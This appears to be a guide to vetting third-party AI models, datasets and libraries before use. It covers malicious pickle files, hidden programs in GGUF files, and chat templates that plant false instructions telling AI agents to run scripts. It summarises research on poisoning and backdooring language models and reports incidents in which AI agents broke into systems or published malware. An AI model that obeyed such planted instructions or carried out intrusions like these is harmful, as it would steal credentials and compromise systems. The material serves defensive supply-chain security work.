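# Testing externally sourced AI models, datasets and libraries before use

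## What is brought in from outside, and why its supplier's results are not enough

Externally sourced AI components are models, datasets, adapters and software libraries that one organisation makes and another uses. Most AI systems consist largely of such components, since few organisations have the resources to train a large model from scratch. Testing them before use is part of supply chain security, which deals with faults and attacks that reach a product through its components. The working rule is to treat a component as untrusted, which means not relying on any of its properties, such as its accuracy or the safety of its file, until the user or someone independent of the supplier has checked that property.

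### How an AI system comes together

The usual starting point is a base model. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which are set by a long and costly training run on a very large body of examples. Other people then adapt it. A fine-tune is a base model trained further on a smaller dataset, which changes its weights. An adapter leaves the base weights as they are and adds a small set of extra ones. It fits only the exact base version it was trained on, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the result of loading it onto any other version as undefined behaviour. Some developers merge several models by averaging their weights, with no further training. Others publish compressed copies, most often through quantisation, which stores each weight with less numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.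 A quantised copy can keep the original's name even though its outputs differ.

An AI system needs datasets and software as well as a model. Developers use data for training and testing, and many systems also search a collection of documents while they answer. Libraries load the weights, run the calculations and connect the model to everything else. Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much software this involves by tracing the dependencies of 48 open-source projects commonly used in production. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which pull in more, for a total of 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code.

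Customers of a hosted service can see none of this, because the supplier runs the model and they only send inputs and receive outputs over a network. The supplier can also replace the model without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months, while customers had no changelog and no older version to return to.

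Most public models and datasets reach their users through Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload them. It held about 2.56 million model repositories and more than 800,000 datasets in the snapshot behind *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models descend from which in an earlier snapshot of 1.86 million models. One base model from IBM had 146 derivatives over five generations, many of them made by outside developers. Anyone who picks a model far down such a tree depends on the developers of every model it descends from. The same study found that model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits, become shorter and more often come from templates further down the tree. About a third of the models had no card. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites two earlier surveys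 that also found gaps in documentation. Only 14% of the 159,000 models in one survey disclosed their training data, and 96% of the 1.82 million in the other had at least one critical metadata field missing or wrong.

The derivatives also come largely from a few model families. By February 2026, 69% of new fine-tunes and other adaptations started from one family, Alibaba's Qwen, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). A fault in such a popular base model could spread to many of the models built on it.

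### What a supplier's own figures cover

Suppliers usually publish test results, which may be accurate, but they choose the tests. Rerunning those tests can confirm the results, but different tests are needed to find out whether the selection was favourable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government unit that evaluates advanced models, did both when it examined DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model. CAISI first reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to check its own set-up for errors. It then compared the model with leading US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected for its technical report and, separately, on others the report had left out. On CAISI's overall measure, the model was about eight months behind the US frontier, as summarised in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI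 evaluation*.

A supplier's results can also differ from the user's for more ordinary reasons. The published figures may describe the original model, while the user has downloaded a quantised copy or a fine-tuned version from a stranger who copied the original's model card. The supplier may have tested on clean English text, while the user works with scanned letters in Portuguese. A supplier that does not know an attacker has entered its systems will also keep publishing its old results.

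### Three kinds of fault

A component can run malicious code on the machine that loads it, contain behaviour that somebody deliberately altered, or work badly without anyone intending harm. These faults need separate tests.

Malicious code is the most familiar risk. On 12 May 2026, attackers published version 2.4.6 of the official Python library of Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral (2026) reported that merely importing this version on a Linux machine started a background process that collected passwords and access keys. The package was available for about three hours. Nothing was wrong with Mistral's models, so a tester using the library to measure a model's accuracy would probably have obtained normal scores while the process stole the machine's credentials. Attackers have also uploaded model files that run code as soon as someone opens them.

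A virus scanner cannot detect deliberately altered behaviour in a model, because there is no malicious program to find. Attackers can fine-tune an existing model on poisoned data, meaning data altered to make the model misbehave, or they can edit the weights directly. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) covers both methods. Testers are most concerned about backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only under a condition chosen by the attacker. This condition, called the trigger, may be a phrase, a patch in an image, a topic or a date. For example, a bank might download a model that sorts customers' emails, which someone has trained to mark every message containing a certain product code as "no action needed". A malware scan would find nothing, because the file contains only numbers, and the accuracy test would miss the backdoor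 if none of the bank's test emails contained the product code.

A model can be defective even if nobody has tampered with it. Cesarano and Monperrus note that quantisation can measurably lower accuracy on tasks that require precise numerical reasoning and on cases close to a decision boundary. For example, a clinic might use a quantised model to flag laboratory values above a safe limit. The model could get the obvious cases right but misclassify values just over the limit. A malware scan would not detect this defect, nor would a search for backdoors, because the model has no trigger to find. The clinic would discover the problem only by testing enough borderline values.

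### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. A provenance attestation records which build system produced a file and from which source code. Both are useful. The malicious Mistral library bypassed the company's normal release process, and GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that no tag, commit or release run in the public repository corresponded to version 2.4.6, so anyone who required such a match had grounds to reject it.

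The attack that spread to Mistral began at TanStack, a maker of web software. An attacker submitted a proposed code change, and a misconfigured automatic job ran it with the project's privileges. The code planted altered files in a shared cache. When the official release job later loaded that cache, the attacker's code read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish 84 malicious package files. Their attestations were cryptographically valid and gave the correct repository and build process. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used framework for grading build security, concluded that a signed artifact is not necessarily trustworthy.

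The SLSA project also corrected several reports that these packages had met its Level 3. The build service reached only Level 2, which authenticates a package's origin but does not require builds to be isolated from one another. Level 3 requires that isolation and would have stopped the poisoned cache. Even so, a Level 3 attestation shows only that the platform built the package faithfully from its source code, which may itself be malicious.

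The difficulty is greater with models. An independent party can often compile ordinary software a second time and expose tampering by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files. But two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so a mismatch between trained models is not evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how an attacker inside a legitimate training cluster can therefore produce a backdoored model with a fully valid attestation. Google (2025), which helped bring signing to models, states the same limit as an assumption that the training infrastructure was trustworthy.

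### The joint government guidance

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) is the most widely endorsed official advice on these risks. The directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published it on 16 October 2025 and a revised edition in March 2026, together with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The advice is for organisations that develop or deploy AI, from those that build everything in-house to those that outsource the whole system and supply only the training data. It divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services.

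The official list of changes, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), shows that the revision added two sections on testing. Under the first, on data, organisations should quarantine external datasets on dedicated, isolated systems, scan them automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move them inside only after "verifying a base level of security". Under the second, on models, organisations should test performance at the start and periodically afterwards to verify that a model behaves consistently and as expected. The agencies warn that a comparison is invalid if its reference data is poisoned.

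They leave open nearly everything a tester has to decide. They name no test for poisoning, no measure of performance and no error rate at which an organisation should reject a model, and they do not define the base level of security. They acknowledge that each organisation must set priorities through its own risk assessment and consult more detailed technical guidance, and that the effectiveness of the available security tools can be hard to verify. They also suggest that users rebuild a model from its published components and check the result with a checksum, but this comparison fails for trained weights.

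The same section of the guidance advises organisations to take models from "trusted and reputable providers where possible" and to "treat all content sourced from the web as untrusted". These are in tension because almost every public model arrives over the web, including those from reputable providers. Organisations can follow both by using reputation to choose which component to try first, but not to decide which tests it must pass. TanStack and Mistral were both reputable providers when their packages became malicious.

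Many organisations would struggle to list what they ought to test. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British study by Plexal and GCSCC, found that 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain. The survey covered only 18 people at 13 organisations, so the figure is only indicative.

### Measuring errors, and what zero errors means

A test set is a collection of inputs, with known correct answers, that the developers did not use in training. The error rate is the share of these inputs that the model gets wrong, and aggregate accuracy is the share it gets right, reported as one figure for the whole set.

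A test that sorts items into suspect and clean can flag something harmless (a false alarm) or pass something bad (a miss). How much each error matters in practice depends on how rare the bad cases are. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 contain a backdoor, and a scanner misses 10% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the clean ones. It will correctly flag 9 models and wrongly flag about 50, so roughly five in six of its alarms are false even though both error rates seem acceptable.

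Testing also depends on how much access the tester has. In white-box testing, the tester has the weights and can watch the model's internal activity. A hosted service normally allows only black-box testing, in which the tester works only with inputs and outputs.

Any measured rate comes from a sample, so it needs a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. If a model answers 450 of 500 cases correctly, its measured accuracy is 90% and the interval runs from about 87% to 93%.

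The usual formula breaks down when a test finds no failures at all, because it then gives a margin of zero. The correct margin takes only a few lines to derive. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

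Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication, and gave it for *n* above 30. In AI testing, a true failure rate of 1% is still compatible with 300 clean trials. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials. Some statisticians use a stricter, two-sided interval and set the chance at 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the bound to about 3.7/*n*.

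The rule also depends on two conditions that testers can easily break. The trials must be independent, and 300 rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300. The trials must also resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. A backdoor is designed to break this second condition. If its trigger is a phrase that no ordinary customer would type, even a million clean trials on ordinary messages cannot show what the model will do when an attacker types it.

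### The order of the tests

Testing starts with files and libraries, because these checks take little effort and because every later test involves loading the component, which is when malicious code would run. Datasets come next, since a corrupted test set would make every result measured with it unreliable. The tester can then measure ordinary performance, broken down by subgroup (a part of the test cases that share a property, such as a language or a type of scanner). Those results are the baseline for the last two steps. In one, the tester tries adversarial inputs, which someone has chosen or altered to make the model fail. In the other, the tester checks that the model gives equivalent answers when an input, a setting or a version changes in ways that should not matter.

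The last step is to search for hidden triggers, first by running the model and then by examining its weights. This search takes the most computing time and expertise and gives the least certain answers, so it makes sense to do it only on components that have passed all the less demanding checks.

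## Receiving model files and libraries safely

A downloaded model is a folder of files, and some of those files can run code when a library opens them. Intake checks keep a malicious component away from passwords and internal systems, and record exactly which files the later test results apply to.

### Why a model can be a program

Saving a model requires serialisation, which turns the linked objects that make up the model in memory into a sequence of bytes from which another computer can rebuild them. Pickle, Python's long-standing serialisation format, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects. These instructions can call any Python function, so opening a pickle file can start a program. PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, saves weights in an archive that contains a pickle and usually has a name ending in .bin, .pt or .pth.

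Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default refused to load pickles that do more than restore weights, but other libraries can still be vulnerable. Until version 1.0.26 of PyTorch Image Models, a collection of vision models, opening a malicious checkpoint (a saved model file) could run an attacker's code, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code* (2026).

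A repository can also contain ordinary Python files, which developers add when the standard libraries do not yet support a model's design. Hugging Face's libraries run these files only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. A configuration file, usually config.json, names the code to load. A flaw in how a library reads that file can bypass the setting. In Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, a malicious configuration file could make the library fetch and run an attacker's code even with the setting off. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. SC Media gives a narrower range, 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also have an optional package called kernels, and estimates that users downloaded those versions 232 million times in six months. Both sources treat version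 5.3.0 and later as safe.

Chat models come with a small program called a chat template. Before every reply, it combines the user's message, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions into the exact text that the model reads. Developers write templates in a language called Jinja. An unrestricted Jinja engine can give a malicious template access to the operating system, so many programs use a restricted one. Even in a restricted engine, a template can add sentences that the user never sees, and a model connected to tools may act on them.

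Libraries can run code when installed or first imported, and each may bring in other libraries that do the same. Datasets can run code too. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems through a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited a loader that ran custom code and a template in a configuration file, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). From the machine that processed the dataset, the agent collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) notes that OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation.

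### What safer file formats prevent

The simplest protection against malicious pickles is to use a format that contains no instructions, such as safetensors. A safetensors file begins with a table giving the name, shape and position of each tensor, or block of weights. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loader only copies into memory. The loader also rejects any file whose tensors do not exactly fill the space after the table, as Düzgün explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), so an attacker cannot append a program to the end.

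GGUF is the usual format for running quantised models on an ordinary computer. According to Pillar Security, quantisation can make a model 50–75% smaller, and a single GGUF file holds everything needed to run it, including the chat template. The weights are also plain numbers. However, programs that read GGUF use only the parts of the file that the header points to and ignore anything after the last tensor, so an attacker can store data there without changing the model's behaviour or causing a warning.

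Neither format protects against risks from other files in the repository. A safetensors model still comes with a configuration file, often a chat template in a separate file, and sometimes Python code. Changing the format also does not remove a backdoor, because the conversion preserves the weights that produce it.

### The intake procedure

The first four steps take place before the download, and the component does not run until the ninth.

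1. Confirm the publisher and the exact name. Follow the link from the publisher's own website, because a search result or trending list may lead to an imitation. On Hugging Face, an address consists of an account name and a model name, and only the account name identifies the publisher. Ignore download counts and likes, which attackers can inflate.

2. Pin a version. Libraries normally fetch whatever is newest at that moment. Specify one commit instead, which is a saved state of the repository with its own identifier. A branch name such as "main" does not work as a pin, because its contents change. For a software library, fix the exact version of the package and of every package it depends on.

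3. Record the hash. SHA-256, the usual method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated number, and finding a different file with the same hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Copy the publisher's listed hash now and compare it with the hash of the downloaded file later. An attacker who controls the page can change both the file and the listed hash, so look for the hash in a second place if there is one.

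4. Check the signature, using a key or identity that the publisher has confirmed somewhere other than the download page. For a library, also check that the public source repository has a matching release. If there is no signature, write that down.

5. Download into quarantine, on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or access keys and cannot reach the internal network. Use a plain download tool, since a library's loading command may download the files and open them in one step.

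6. List every file and compare the total size with what the model should need. The weights take up roughly their number multiplied by the bytes used for each, so a model with one billion weights at two bytes each needs about 2 GB. The table below gives the files to look for.

7. Scan the files with an antivirus program and with a scanner made for model formats. Count an error or an unfinished scan as a failure.

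8. Convert any pickle to safetensors. This has to happen in quarantine, without a network connection, because the conversion opens the pickle. Check that the names, shapes and values of the tensors match before and after. Do not quantise the model in the same step, because that changes the weights, and an attacker can build a model that misbehaves only once someone has quantised it.

9. Load the component without credentials or network access. Leave no access keys in the environment variables, which are settings that every program on the machine can read, and make no exception for traffic to Hugging Face.

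10. Log what the process tries to do, including the attempts that the system blocks. Loading a model means reading its files and filling memory. It gives a process no reason to open a command shell, read stored keys or contact an unfamiliar address. Elastic, a security software company, studied the July intrusion and recommends alerts on such actions even when they come from a trusted AI tool.

11. Enter the result in a bill of materials, which is a list of everything a system contains. The entry should give the publisher, the commit, the hash of each file before and after conversion, the base model, and the libraries used with their versions. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two common formats, both have fields for models and datasets.

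| File | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| .bin, .pt, .pth, .ckpt, .pkl | Assume it contains a pickle. Use the publisher's safetensors copy if there is one, or convert it in quarantine. |
| .safetensors | Compare its size with the expected number of weights. |
| .gguf | Check that the file ends where the last tensor ends, and read the chat template inside it. |
| config.json | Look for references to Python code or to another repository. |
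| .py | Read it in full before allowing it to run. |
| chat_template.jinja, tokenizer_config.json | Look for commands, web addresses and instructions to the model. |
| .bat, .sh, .ps1, .exe | Reject it unless the publisher can explain it, because loading a model does not require one. |

### The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its Hugging Face address was openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). Soon afterwards another account offered Open-OSS/privacy-filter, with a nearly identical model card. This was typosquatting, the use of a name that people will mistake for a familiar one.

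HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of an OpenAI repository that the security company discovered on 7 May. The imitation's instructions differed from OpenAI's only in telling users to run a script. The script printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, that command installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

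The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. The company does not say how many computers were infected.

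Checking the account name would have caught the imitation at the first step. The file list was also a warning, because it included a Windows batch file. Later checks were less reliable. The data-stealing program checked for signs of a virtual machine, including a small disk, little memory and few processors, and many quarantine machines fit that description. HiddenLayer observed it sending data from a sandbox, but if a sandbox that looked less like a real computer had logged nothing suspicious, that would have been weak evidence of safety. On Linux the command failed without an error message, so a tester there might have noticed only the attempt to reach the text-sharing site. The attacker could also replace the command on that site without changing the repository, so the repository's hashes would still have matched.

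### The Diffusers flaws

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, and users download it about 7 million times a month. In March 2026, Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran reported two flaws in it to Hugging Face. A GitHub user called Vancir reported three related variants. All of them let code run even though the user had left trust_remote_code off. The three official entries covering them have severity scores of 8.8, 7.5 and 8.8 out of 10, according to The Hacker News.

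The flaws arose because Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a model, then examined the files again to decide what to load. If the second examination found code that the first had missed, the library ran it without the user's approval. In one flaw, the two stages used different rules to recognise custom code. In another, the library fetched the configuration file and the remaining files in separate requests, each for the newest version, so an attacker could change the repository after the check. The attacker had about 0.3 seconds to do this in Zaban and Shani's tests. That is too short to target one person reliably, but a popular repository has enough downloads that a change would fall within that interval for some of them.

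Two of Vancir's variants affected people who already had the model in a local folder, because Diffusers then skipped the download stage, including the check. An organisation that downloaded models into quarantine and loaded them from there could therefore have less protection from this setting than one that loaded them straight from the web.

Pinning a commit would have closed the timing gap, because both requests would have returned the same version. Pinning would not have helped against malicious code already in that version, but the tester would have found that code by listing the files. Code that the library fetched from a second repository needed its own intake check. The Hacker News reports that the maintainers gave similar advice to anyone unable to upgrade, including searching local copies for unexpected Python files. Version 0.38.0 fixed the flaws by moving the check to the point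 where the library loads the code.

### The five malicious GGUF models

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face took them down on 29 November, according to 黃's Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. The number of people affected may be smaller than the number of downloads.

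Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Each file contained a Windows program, stored after the last tensor, that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The program could do nothing by itself, and the chat templates were harmless at first. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the account created its repositories on 22 November and replaced both templates on the 26th. The new templates instructed the models to begin every answer with a command. Pasting that command into PowerShell, a Windows command line, would have extracted and started the hidden program.

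The other three models, from an account called timdedid, contained no hidden program. When a message contained "What is", their template inserted a false system instruction for any AI agent with access to PowerShell to download and run a script.

ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of these files. The sixth step would have caught them if the tester had read the templates and compared the end of the last tensor with the end of the file. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does both checks without running the model and can write a clean copy with the same weights. The publisher check also gave grounds for suspicion, because Mir2k was a new account with 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting. Pinning would have been only a partial defence, because a user who had pinned one of Mir2k's earlier versions would still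 have had the hidden program on disk, though not the template that led to it.

### The models published by an AI agent

JFrog, a software security company, reported another case in *The Agent That Robbed Itself* on 24 November 2026. An attack agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, uploaded a supposed version of Meta's Llama model whose files contained a credential-stealing program. Fourteen seconds later, the agent tested the model on its own machine, which published its own API key and database password. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent. ThreatRoundup summarises the findings in *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

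The model's configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, two pickles contained the same program, and the chat template contained code meant to break out of its engine. Current default settings block all of these attacks, because trust_remote_code is off, PyTorch does not load the pickles, and Transformers uses a restricted template engine. Some model servers use an unrestricted engine, where the template could have succeeded.

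Five hours later the same account published a supposed Mistral model with seven billion weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The repository contained no weights, which would have been obvious to anyone who checked the file list, since seven billion weights at two bytes each take up about 14 GB.

The agent's program sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, using an access key stored in the program. A firewall that allowed traffic to Hugging Face for model downloads might therefore have let the data out. Loading the model without network access would have stopped the upload, and a machine without credentials would have had little to steal. For servers that must fetch models themselves, ThreatRoundup recommends allowing downloads and blocking uploads. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no victim other than the agent.

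### The LiteLLM releases

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use language models from many suppliers. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through a compromised dependency, the security scanner Trivy. The malicious versions collected credentials and files and sent them to a remote server. Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) explains that installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger this, while 1.82.7 had to be imported.

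Daniel Hnyk found that the two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 46 minutes and were downloaded 46,996 times in that period (Willison, *LiteLLM Hack*, 2026). The count may be too low, because Willison had written a day earlier that the danger lasted a few hours. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had not pinned its version tightly enough to avoid the malicious releases.

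Pinning litellm to an exact earlier version would have kept the malicious releases out. Waiting a few days before installing any new release would also have worked, because PyPI blocked these versions within hours. Confirming the publisher would not have helped, because the attackers used a genuine token. The project's discussion page was also unreliable during the attack. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the owner's account closed the public report as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

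Two malicious versions of Lightning, a library for training models, appeared on PyPI on 30 April 2026. Costa notes in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that neither had a matching release on GitHub, so the fourth intake step would have exposed them, as it would have exposed the malicious Mistral library. Organisations that had already installed a malicious version of LiteLLM or Lightning could have used a bill of materials to find which systems contained it and whose credentials needed replacing.

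### What the scan of three million repositories missed

Düzgün's scan found five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories, but this rate of about one in 655,000 is a poor estimate of the risk of downloading any particular model. Düzgün was looking for malicious GGUF files, which can occur in only some of the repositories, and the scan examined 572,184 chat templates. The malicious models were mostly "uncensored" models from little-known accounts. Someone who tries many models of that kind runs a higher risk than an organisation that uses only a few established publishers.

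The scan also captured a single day, after Hugging Face had removed the agent's repositories and the imitation Privacy Filter. A few days later, JFrog found 3,501 malicious Spaces, which are Hugging Face pages that host demonstrations. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes how these Spaces led visitors through GitHub to an outside website that offered the malware. A scan of model files would not have found the malware, because it was never in a model file.

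With malicious files this rare, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean repository in 1,000 would produce about 3,270 false alarms alongside the five real cases. Narrow rules based on known attack methods reduce false alarms, but they make it easier for a new method to get past the scanner.

Some attackers have evaded scanners with fairly small changes. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had apparently been on Hugging Face for more than eight months. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains that their pickles were deliberately broken. Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before it reached the damage. Hugging Face's scanner reported an error when it reached the damage, but failed to flag the dangerous instructions before it. Hugging Face has since improved the scanner, but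 in March 2026 a 10.2 KB pickle disguised as a Qwen2 language model was still downloaded 108 times in three days. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports that every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not finished. Checking the file's size would have exposed it, because it was far too small to hold a language model.

Malware can also be stored in a model's weights. EvilModel, a 2021 study cited by Düzgün, hid a program in the least significant digits of the weights. Such a program needs other code to extract it, but a clean copy of the model with the same weights would still contain it. Weights can also contain a backdoor, which malware scanners cannot detect.

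## Checking a dataset before training or testing on it

A dataset needs checking before use because its faults can become part of a model or distort test results. Many faults are accidental, such as wrong labels and repeated records, but others come from deliberate data poisoning. The checks take place in quarantine because some dataset loaders run code.

### The procedure

1. Establish where the data came from. Find out who collected the records, from which websites or people, who labelled them and what written definitions the labellers followed. Without definitions, nobody can say whether a label is wrong.

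2. Check that the copy matches what the publisher released by comparing hashes. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures stored there. These datasets need a separate hash for every item. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance on AI data written with US, British and New Zealand agencies, estimates that about $1,000 often buys enough expired domains to poison such a dataset, and that $60 is enough in some cases. A matching hash does not rule out poison that was there before publication.

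3. Check the format, duplicates, missing values and class balance. A class is one of the categories that a label can name. Small classes deserve a closer look, because a few bad records can make up much of their content. In extremely unbalanced datasets, poisoning 0.3% of the records can give an attack success rate above 95%, according to *RPP* (2026).

4. Relabel a random sample. Two people should label each record without seeing the original label, and a third should settle their disagreements. If 50 of 500 original labels turn out to be wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 7% to 13%. Draw some records from every class, since error rates can differ widely between classes.

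5. Look for clusters tied to one source or label. An embedding model turns each record into a list of numbers, with similar records receiving similar numbers, so that software can group them. Read examples from any group in which nearly all records share a source or a label. In text, also look for phrases that occur almost only with one label.

6. Test for overlap with the evaluation set. Hashes find exact copies. Near-copies need a looser comparison, such as a search for long runs of shared words or for very similar embeddings.

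7. Train small models on different parts of the data and compare their answers. This costs the most, so it comes last.

### How data poisoning works

An attacker must first get records into the dataset, perhaps by editing public web pages, contributing to a crowdsourced collection or working for a labelling contractor. Wikipedia, for example, publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can time edits to be copied before volunteers notice them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites an analysis estimating that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia was open to this attack.

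The attacker's records pair certain inputs with the outputs the attacker wants. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to the examples, and it treats the attacker's examples like any others. What the model learns depends on the kind of poison:

- General degradation makes the model worse at everything. The experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) did this by mixing gibberish or unexpected French translations into the training text. An ordinary accuracy test can reveal the damage if it is large enough.
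- Targeted errors affect one subject or class. An attacker might relabel complaints about one product as praise. Overall accuracy would hardly change, but accuracy on messages about that product would fall.
- A backdoor comes from examples that contain its trigger. To plant the one in the bank's email model, an attacker would add emails that contain the product code and label them all "no action needed".

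### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data an attacker controlled, which suggested that large models were safer because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The larger models received proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and trained each combination three times.

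The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team gave the models 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of their output, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to write about 155,000 documents of the same length.

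In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion weights is small compared with the leading models. The study did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic adds that the main obstacle for attackers is getting their text into a particular dataset, more than writing enough documents.

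### What later work found

*TARE* (2026) describes a separate set-up with a model of 410 million weights, in which the attack also reached full strength at 250 documents. More complex behaviours seem to need far more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that made an AI agent download and run an attacker's script when a request mentioned a file path containing "anthropic". The poison was 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. The backdoor survived clean assistant training. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%, and in a single run with 2,500 documents it was 1.4%. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, against 58.3% for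 the clean model, so a capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

Results conflict on whether larger models are harder to clean. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate rose with model size. By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poison placed in public discussions to change which of two things a model prefers. After assistant training, models with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million or more kept under 15%.

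The number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning varies too. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that about 50 were enough to make a model answer "Sure" after a trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) reports no success in making a model issue a hidden tool call with fewer than 750 examples, even when they made up almost half the dataset. In *Checkerboard* (2026), a single altered training image produced an attack success rate of 74% against an image classifier.

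The share of poisoned records can still matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden liking for a person, country or religion, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, the same 40% share. A tester therefore cannot assume that any fixed number or percentage of bad records is harmless.

### What a random sample can find

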